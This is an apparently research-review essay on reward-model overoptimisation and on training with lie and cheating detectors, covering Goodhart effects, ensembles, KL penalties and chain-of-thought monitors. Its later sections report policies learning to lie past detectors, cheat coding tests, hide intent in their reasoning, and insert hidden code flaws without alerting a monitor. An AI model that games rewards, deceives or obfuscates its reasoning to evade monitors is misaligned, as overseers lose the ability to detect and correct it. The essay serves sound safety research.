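$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\; s = \frac{s}{2}.$$

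Half of any high score is quality, on average, and the other half is error.

A developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the highest score averages $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.55$, and the quality of that answer averages 1.77. A developer who could see quality directly would choose an answer whose quality averages 2.51.

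| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

As the sample grows, the score overstates the quality of the highest-scoring answer by more and more, but the quality itself never falls. With errors like these, a developer should still pick that answer.

### When a few errors are enormous

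Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when they are more common. An error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential, meaning that $e^{tx}\Pr(E > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$.

Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for every $x$ above 1. A policy could keep nearly all its behaviour and raise the share of answers with an error above some threshold $T$ to $10/T$. Each of those answers gets more than $T$ undeserved points, so together they add more than 10 points to the average score. The table shows the resulting KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

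| Threshold $T$ | Original share of answers above it | New share | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0.01% | 0.0024 |

As the threshold rises, the KL divergence needed to gain the same 10 points falls toward zero. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

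In the second row, 99% of the answers are the kind the policy gave before. The other 1% stand out because the reward model scores them far too high. If those errors are independent of quality, these answers are no better than the rest, so the average score has risen by more than 10 points without any rise in average quality. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the policy has hardly changed.

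The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also considered a developer who keeps only the answers that score above some threshold. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. As the developer raises the threshold, the average quality of the remaining answers falls back toward that of unselected answers. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently light tail, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

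El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also trace the outcome to the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They prove that this tail determines whether Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that further optimisation is useless for the goal, or strong, meaning that it is harmful.

Heavy tails make this failure possible, but training may not find the policies that exploit them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts and searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by about 0.02 points. They could search only a tiny part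 of the possible texts, and later reward models may differ.

Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce new errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both fell below the cap.

### Overoptimisation curves

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human judges with a large reward model. They used this "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a policy against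 each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

At first, the gold score and the proxy score rose together. Later the gold score fell while the proxy score went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, one for best-of-$n$ sampling and one for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

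Here $R$ is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting policies. $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation initially improves the gold score, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the gains decay. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The reinforcement learning formula breaks down very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

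The square root appears because gains from selection grow slowly. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy that moves $K$ nats from its starting point can raise its average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Quadrupling the divergence therefore only doubles the maximum gain.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is approximately $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 nats for 100 samples. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha_{\text{bon}}/(2\beta_{\text{bon}})$. With invented values of $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.2$, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the gold score using up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held for up to 60,000.

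PPO can move a policy much further than best-of-$n$, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. It also used far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Plotting gold score against proxy score made the two methods look much more alike.

Larger proxies held up better under optimisation. Under PPO, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size performed little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not help.

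Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which its gold score peaked, or the gap between its proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

### Why the gold score falls

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in quality, because with such errors quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For example, longer answers might always be better within the range of lengths in the reward model's training data, but not beyond it. On this view, $\beta$ falls as the proxy gets larger because larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar text.

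Heavy tails are another possible cause, but Kwa and colleagues doubt it, given the light tails they found. They suggest instead that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about any answer whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For the middling answers, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. An answer needs either rare quality or a lucky error to score above 4, and the lucky errors are several hundred times more common. Strong selection therefore yields almost only middling answers, even though the errors have light tails and no bias at any level of quality. (The paper gives the average quality of the top scorers in the limit as 0, but the formulas put it at 1, the top of the middling range.)

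In this example, quality levels off but does not fall. It would fall only if the features that earn undeserved points also made answers worse, as padding does. Kwa and colleagues say researchers still need to find out why answers with large scoring errors are so often bad.

### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The experiment by Gao and colleagues measures how far the proxy diverges from the gold model, but not how far the gold model diverges from human judgement. If both reward models overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will raise both scores, and the padding will look like a real improvement. Reward models tend to share such biases, as Fein and colleagues found for length and flattery. The curves may therefore understate how early overoptimisation begins by human judgement.

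The gold model's labels were also noise-free, whereas human annotators often disagree. The researchers did not expect their policies to be capable of adversarial strategies, so they warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that are.

Later experiments have relaxed some of these conditions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall with public models and, in some experiments, flipped 25% of the labels, but their gold standard was still a reward model.

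### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They consider a policy that may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point and a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons, and prove that the gain in true reward is at most

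$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The proof treats optimisation as choosing from a list of independent draws from a bell curve. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and contains no information about any other response. However the developers use the labels, they can't do better than the best of those $2pM$ draws. The expected advantage of that best draw grows with the square root of the logarithm of $2pM$.

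The formula suggests how far to let a policy move. If $p$ is 1%, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats of movement, and ten times as many would support only about 2.3 nats more. Movement beyond the limit can't raise the guaranteed ceiling and may exploit the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the number of training comparisons, $M$, affects the gold score that best-of-$n$ can reach. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

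Adding more data therefore brings sharply diminishing gains. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test. That curve also fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, although the square root fitted better for the larger proxies.

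I find the fit surprising, because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to such responses, and the theory represents this with only a single number, $p$. The researchers also didn't train a policy. They either picked the best of the sampled responses or reweighted them to imitate a policy trained with a KL penalty, so it's still unclear whether the law holds under PPO or with human labels.

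### Losing track of quality and losing the ranking of policies

Optimising a score can make it a worse measure of individual answers and a worse way to compare policies. The bell-curve example shows both effects.

Across all answers in that example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among the winners of best-of-100 selection it is 0.39, because the winners' scores lie in a narrow range while their errors still vary widely. The score also overstates a winner's quality by about 1.8 points on average. The reward model has not changed, and an extra point of score still predicts half a point of quality. A different reward model with independent errors that was not used in the selection would give the winners an average score of 1.8, which matches their average quality.

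We can compare the best-of-100 policy with a policy whose answers are each 2 points better than the starting policy's, for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

| Policy | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 by score | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Every answer improved by 2 points | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The reward model ranks the worse of the two policies higher because the developers optimised only that policy for the reward model's score. But within each policy's answers, a higher score still indicates higher quality on average.

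Optimisation can also make scores wrong while leaving the ranking of policies correct, as it would if it inflated every policy's score by the same 1.8 points. The ranking would be enough for a developer deciding which policy to release, but an auditor who has to report how good that policy is would also need its score to be accurate.

After the gold score peaked in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the proxy ranked checkpoints from the same run in the opposite order to the gold model, scoring later ones higher. A score with an upper limit can also saturate, so that it no longer ranks what it measures. If the teacher in the spelling example drilled the class until every pupil got all 20 words right, the test would no longer show which pupils could spell.

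### Ensembles and KL penalties

If reward models make different errors, developers can limit the damage by training several of them, called an ensemble, and combining their scores. In the bell-curve example, averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the quality of the highest-scoring of 100 answers from 1.77 to 2.29, close to the maximum of 2.51. If half of each model's error variance came from a mistake they all shared, the figure would be only 1.98. Even an unlimited number of such models would not raise it above 2.05.

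Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining scores, using ensembles of five:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, equal to $\lambda$ times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and all score another answer 3. The first answer has the higher average, 3.4 to 3, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher if the lowest score is used instead, 3 to 2. It also ranks higher with the disagreement penalty, which at $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the first answer's score to about −0.5 and leaves the second's at 3.

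In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the researchers saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or the disagreement penalty. Using the plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model.

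PPO was harder to control. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, the researchers needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

A KL penalty on its own may do little more than stop training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a penalty made the policy settle sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. A penalty can still keep a policy from moving past the point where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't increase the highest score the policy can reach.

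The five reward models in each ensemble were also very similar. Coste and colleagues trained them from the same pretrained model on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Such an ensemble can detect errors that arise by chance in one training run, but not a preference for long answers that all five learned from the labels, or a bias inherited from their shared base model of the kind Christian and colleagues found. Disagreements between reward models with different base models and different data should reveal more of these errors, but such models cost more to build.

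Disagreement within an ensemble may also help detect when a policy is exploiting the reward models. In the runs with noisy labels, the variance between the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised the plain average, which suggests that the policy was exploiting individual models. When the reward penalised disagreement, the variance grew by only about 20%. Gold scores were also higher in those runs, which suggests that the improvement was partly real. But once a policy has been trained to avoid disagreement, low disagreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right.

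### Fresh labels on the policy's new outputs

Developers can also update the reward model instead of restraining the policy. They pause training, ask people to compare the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model on their judgments, and resume training. This addresses extremal effects directly, because the unfamiliar outputs become part of the reward model's training data.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If developers divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted final gold score rises by

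$$\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k.$$

With invented values of $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 1$, $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, the predicted gain is 3.1 after one round and 7.3 after four. The prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it. The formula must also fail for very large $k$, because the gain would otherwise have no limit. Fresh labels don't reduce the part of the loss that $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ captures, including regressional effects, because every new reward model has its own errors.

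People can label only a small share of a policy's outputs, so it matters which ones they see. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, select answers on which the reward model and the starting policy disagree most. They measure the conflict for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

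where each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is an average and a standard deviation over several sampled responses to the same prompt. If a response's reward is 2 standard deviations above average and its log probability is 1 below, the conflict is 3.

A large conflict between the reward model and the policy may mean that the reward model has information the policy lacks, in which case training will help. It may also mean that neither is a reliable guide to the answer's quality. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, probably because its training data included no cases of environmental harm. The researchers send both kinds of conflict to human labellers because it is difficult to tell them apart automatically. They then retrain the reward model and the policy, and report better alignment on two tasks, even when they started with a biased reward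 model.

This approach assumes that answers that both the policy and the reward model favour are mostly fine, which is risky when the two share a base model or a bias. If both favour flattering answers, those answers produce no conflict, and the labellers may never see them.

### Editing the reward model

Many reward models represent a text internally as a long list of numbers, $h$, and compute its score as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, $r = w^\top h + b$. Developers can reduce a known bias by editing the weights $w$, called the reward head, without retraining the rest of the network.

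Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, do this for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). For each attribute they find a direction $C$ along which the representation tends to change with that attribute. They then subtract some of the reward head's weight along it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\, C.$$

When $\lambda = 1$, movement along $C$ no longer affects the score. Length may also carry some information about quality, so the researchers choose $\lambda$ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary comparisons drops by no more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, they can pick the edits for the attributes that most affect its scores without new labels.

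Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on one benchmark of known biases and from 67.0% to 73.9% on another. On a third, built from pairs in which style conflicts with people's preferences, average accuracy rose from below chance (32.8%) to about chance (50.8%).

The researchers also trained two policies with the original and edited versions of one reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the results.

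| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

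Under the original reward model, the Qwen policy's answers grew by 57 words while their quality barely changed. Under the edited one, they grew by 11 words and their quality improved more. The Llama policy ended up equally good under both, but the edited reward model made it less wordy and less sycophantic. One AI judge gave all the ratings, so its biases could affect the comparison.

The table describes each policy at the end of one training run. It doesn't show whether the edited reward model would also delay the point at which further training lowers quality. The edits cover only attributes that the researchers listed in advance, and with continued training a policy may exploit an error in the reward model involving an attribute that isn't on the list.

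## What happens when a detector of bad behaviour joins the reward

A detector has a narrower purpose than a reward model. It flags an unwanted disposition, such as a tendency to deceive. If developers penalise a policy whenever a detector fires, the detector will probably fire less often. This may be because the policy has stopped misbehaving or because it still misbehaves in ways the detector misses.

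If a detector flags fewer answers after training, the policy may be lying less, or the detector may be missing more of its lies. Suppose a policy lies in 30% of its answers and a detector catches 90% of the lies, so it flags 27% of answers. After training, it flags 3%. The policy may now lie in about 3% of its answers, or it may still lie in 30% while the detector catches only a tenth of the lies. To find out which, researchers need another way to identify lies, one that isn't used in training.

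### Lie detectors in preference labelling

Much of the evidence comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a scheme in which a detector affects training only through the preference labels. The detector checks each response before labelling. Flagged responses go to an expensive reviewer who can recognise lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers a lie to the truth unless the lie is exposed. The policy is then trained on these labels in the usual way.

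The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that nothing has. The detector was a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, using 5% of the examples.

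Simulated labellers gave an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time (the paper gives 5%). After training, GPT-4o judged whether each policy's answers were deceptive. Its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

The outcome depended heavily on the detector's true-positive rate (the share of lies it flags) and on the training algorithm. The researchers compared DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, with GRPO, in which the policy generates new answers and a reward model scores them. The table shows three of the trained policies.

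| Training algorithm | True-positive rate during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the rate of lying rose abruptly to over 85% when the detector's true-positive rate fell below about 70–75%. Under DPO, lying rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic true-positive rates.

A strong KL penalty also helped. When the detector's true-positive rate was around 70%, GRPO policies lied less as the penalty increased, and almost stopped lying at its highest values. With a coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of their answers were undetected lies. When the true-positive rate was around 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty favoured honesty because it kept the policy close to a reference model that seldom lied. With a deceptive reference model, it would presumably have favoured lying.

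Almost all answers from the policy that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of the lies but also caused more false alarms.

### Why lying paid even when the detector caught most lies

The points in this experiment seem to favour honesty. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie earns on average

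$$-t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

points, while the truth earns 1. Lying should therefore pay only when the detector catches less than a third of lies. At a true-positive rate of 57%, a lie should earn only 0.29 points, yet the GRPO policy learned to lie almost all the time.

The calculation assumes that the detector catches the policy's lies as often as it catches the lies in the dataset. GRPO breaks this assumption because it makes high-scoring answers more common, and the lies that score highly are mostly ones the detector misses. If the detector ended up catching only 5% of the policy's lies, each lie would earn 1.85 points on average. The calculation therefore needs the detection rate for lies the policy will tell later, which nobody can measure before training.

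DPO gives a policy less opportunity to find such lies, because the policy doesn't try out its own answers during training. Cundy and Gleave found that the DPO policy's rate of lying roughly followed how often the labels favoured lies.

A strong detector also leaves few undetected lies in the data, so the reward model has little chance to learn what distinguishes them. In a variant of the experiment, a more powerful reward model recognised about 35% of undetected lies when the detector's true-positive rate was 88%, and about 55% when it was 70%. With that drop in the true-positive rate, the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. The researchers doubt that the reward model's improvement can explain the whole jump. They also found that the more powerful reward model needed a better detector to produce an honest policy.

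### When honest answers improve faster

Training can also make honesty more rewarding. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that had to decide whether a computer program was correct. A model that called the program buggy had to give an input that made the program fail, and earned $r$ points if a checker confirmed the failure. A model that called the program correct earned $b$ points without any check, so it could always earn them by bluffing that a buggy program was correct.

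If the model's attempts to show a bug succeed with probability $p$, they earn $pr$ on average, so honesty should win when $pr/b > 1$. For example, if $p = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, then $r$ must be more than about 1.43. The full condition is

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa,$$

where $\tilde p$ gives more weight to programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The term $\kappa$ represents the effect of training on programs that really are correct, which also makes the verdict "correct" more likely. It starts large and shrinks as the model settles on its answers for those programs.

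The team tested the simple condition in seven settings, including code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run that started with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in honesty collapse, defined as at most 20% honest verdicts. A few runs that started just below 1 also avoided collapse, because the models got better at finding valid evidence before bluffing became dominant.

To test this explanation, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for better evidence. On logic puzzles with a starting ratio of 0.95, all four checker runs recovered to 68–85% honesty, while all four lottery runs collapsed.

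A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. At a ratio of 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. They had learned to report bugs that weren't there.

I think these results help explain those of Cundy and Gleave. Training changed the average rewards in both experiments, so their starting values did not determine the outcome. Honest answers became more likely to earn their reward under the checker, as did lies under a weak lie detector.

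### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Larger models could make this kind of training safer, because their internal activity separates truth from lies more clearly. They could also make it riskier, because more capable reward models and policies may be better at exploiting a detector's errors. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They measured undetected deception, meaning deceptive answers that the detector missed.

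Undetected deception fell with model size in both model families whenever the detector's true-positive rate was at least 80%, although the trend was noisier for weaker detectors. At a true-positive rate of 99%, it fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest.

Even 14% is high for a detector that supposedly catches 99% of lies. If it caught 99% of the trained policy's lies, undetected lies could make up at most 1% of the policy's answers. Since they made up 14%, the detector must have missed at least 14% of the lies. The 99% true-positive rate came from the fine-tuning data and evidently did not carry over to the trained policy's answers. The trend with size is encouraging, but the method left substantial deception even in the largest model.

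The researchers also trained detectors on two other datasets and applied them to the original task. These detectors led to about as much undetected deception as the original detector, but they flagged many more honest answers. The table shows the share of honest answers flagged when each detector caught 90% of lies.

| Model | Detector trained on the same task | Detectors trained on other datasets |
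|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.3% | 3.7% and 14% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.9% | 43% and 67% |

For every 100,000 honest answers, the worst Qwen detector would send 67,000 to the expensive reviewers, compared with 1,900 for the original. The detector is meant to reduce the reviewers' work. A similar problem arose when the team trained a detector on other models' text and used it on a policy's own answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of truthful answers at high true-positive rates.

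False alarms do more harm in a version of the scheme that rejects every flagged answer without review, because training then penalises honest answers that trigger the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this version worked about as well as the original when false alarms were rare. But in an early test by Cundy and Gleave, lying became more common again at true-positive rates above 90%, where false alarms were more frequent.

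All these experiments tested lies that contradict facts in the prompt. A monitor that reads the text could spot such lies more easily than a classifier of internal activity, as Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge. Developers would most need internal detectors for lies that the text does not expose.

### Penalties for cheating

Developers can also subtract points from the reward whenever a detector fires. FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied this on coding tasks where models learned to cheat the tests, using deception detectors trained on a different kind of data. Some policies kept cheating but obfuscated it, either in their internal activity or in their written output. Training produced honest policies when the KL penalty and the penalty for triggering the detector were both high enough. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises these results.

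*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) looked more closely at the detector's errors and the size of the penalty. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems that it could solve or cheat on, with ten runs in each condition. Their detectors were probes of the model's internal activity and language models that judged its answers. With a standard penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

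The researchers then simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. A policy cannot exploit random errors, but it can exploit a real detector's tendency to make mistakes on particular kinds of answer. High accuracy before training was therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would work during training.

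A 90% accurate detector with random errors can work because the penalty can make cheating score less on average than an honest attempt. A passing solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. Cheating therefore earned $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$ points on average, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earned $0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$.

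With a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn 0.8 points on average, the same as cheating, so easier problems should favour honesty. In the experiment, every run without a detector learned to cheat on the hard problems, but only 60% did on the easiest set. Payoffs can't fully explain this difference, because cheating always earns more when there is no detector. Wong and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards for correct answers also hold back the growth of cheating.

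Small or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. Larger penalties suppressed it more often, but they also put more pressure on the policy to avoid the detector. In one setting with a strong penalty, the policy ended up giving almost only incorrect answers in 40% of runs. These results are consistent with the finding in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that the penalty must be large enough, but they show that a larger penalty can also do harm.

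More capable judges worked better as training targets, even though all the judges had similar accuracy before training. The final policies trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the standard judge. The standard judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training in the three runs that the researchers examined. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34% on the same answers. Keeping a judge out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate, because different judges can share weaknesses.

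### Better behaviour with a less reliable detector

A policy can improve while the detector gets worse. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in the reward, cheating did not take hold and the probe's readings stayed stable. In seven new runs, the probe also suppressed cheating, but its readings shifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored the same text 0.32 lower when applied to the trained model's internal activity than when applied to the original model's. An auditor could therefore be wrong to rely on the probe after training, even if the policy had improved.

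Removing flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, prevented this shift in the probes' readings. But the model still learned to cheat in some of these runs, and the method did not help with language-model judges.

Another option is to have a frozen copy of the original model read the policy's answers, and to run the probe on that copy. Training can then change the text that the copy reads, but not how the copy represents it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to correct its own false claims. The reward probes scored the quality of each correction or retraction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro evaluated the results separately with web search.

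Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but this includes corrections made with a monitoring system that flagged claims for the model to check. Only 10 percentage points came from the policy making fewer false claims unprompted. The policy made about as many claims per answer as before, so it had not simply become more cautious. The reward probes also selected good corrections equally well whether they read the original model's internal activity or the trained policy's. They caution that this might change with more optimisation.

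Running the detector on a frozen copy of the model does not guarantee honesty. Cundy and Gleave also ran their detector on the original model, and a policy trained with a weak version of it still lied in 93% of its answers. Whether training produces an honest policy also depends on the task, the detector's errors and the amount of training.

A detector can remain accurate through training that doesn't use it. On one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, a probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity after the model's honesty had collapsed. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a detector on a model that did not cheat, then applied it to a later version that did. In a set of 553 responses, it flagged every one that cheated and raised 14 false alarms. When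 they used the detector to guide training, cheating stayed near zero even when they doubled the length of training, and the model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the detector.

### Rewards that act on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning for signs of deception or cheating. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a way to predict whether training will make such monitoring less effective. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports, it divides the reward into two terms:

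$$R = R_{\text{output}} + R_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

One term depends on the final output and the other on the written reasoning. The prediction depends on how they interact. The table gives illustrative examples for a coding task.

| Relation between the terms | Example of a reward for reasoning | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Reward for explaining the solution, when a good explanation also helps to solve the problem | Improves |
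| Orthogonal | Reward for a layout that has no bearing on the solution | No change |
| In conflict | Penalty for reasoning about cheating, when cheating earns a high output reward | Gets worse |

In the last case, a policy can earn both rewards only if its reasoning stops revealing what it does. The researchers classified a set of training environments before training language models in them, then measured how well the reasoning could still be monitored. Conflicting reward terms made monitoring less effective and were also difficult to optimise.

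A penalty's classification depends on the whole reward. If tests reliably catch cheating, a penalty for planning to cheat doesn't conflict with the output reward, because cheating would earn no reward. A developer who doesn't know about a loophole in the tests could put the penalty in the wrong category.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning led it to hide its intent while continuing to cheat. Josh Levy objected that the monitor used in training was given the model's reasoning but not its actions. Hiding the intent may have been easier than solving the problem, and a monitor given both might have made honesty the easier option.

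An Anthropic experiment described in the same essay partly supports this objection. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code without alerting a monitor. Against a monitor that saw only the final code, the model learned to use its reasoning to succeed more often. Training against a second monitor that saw both the reasoning and the code did not prevent this, but training against the two monitors together did.

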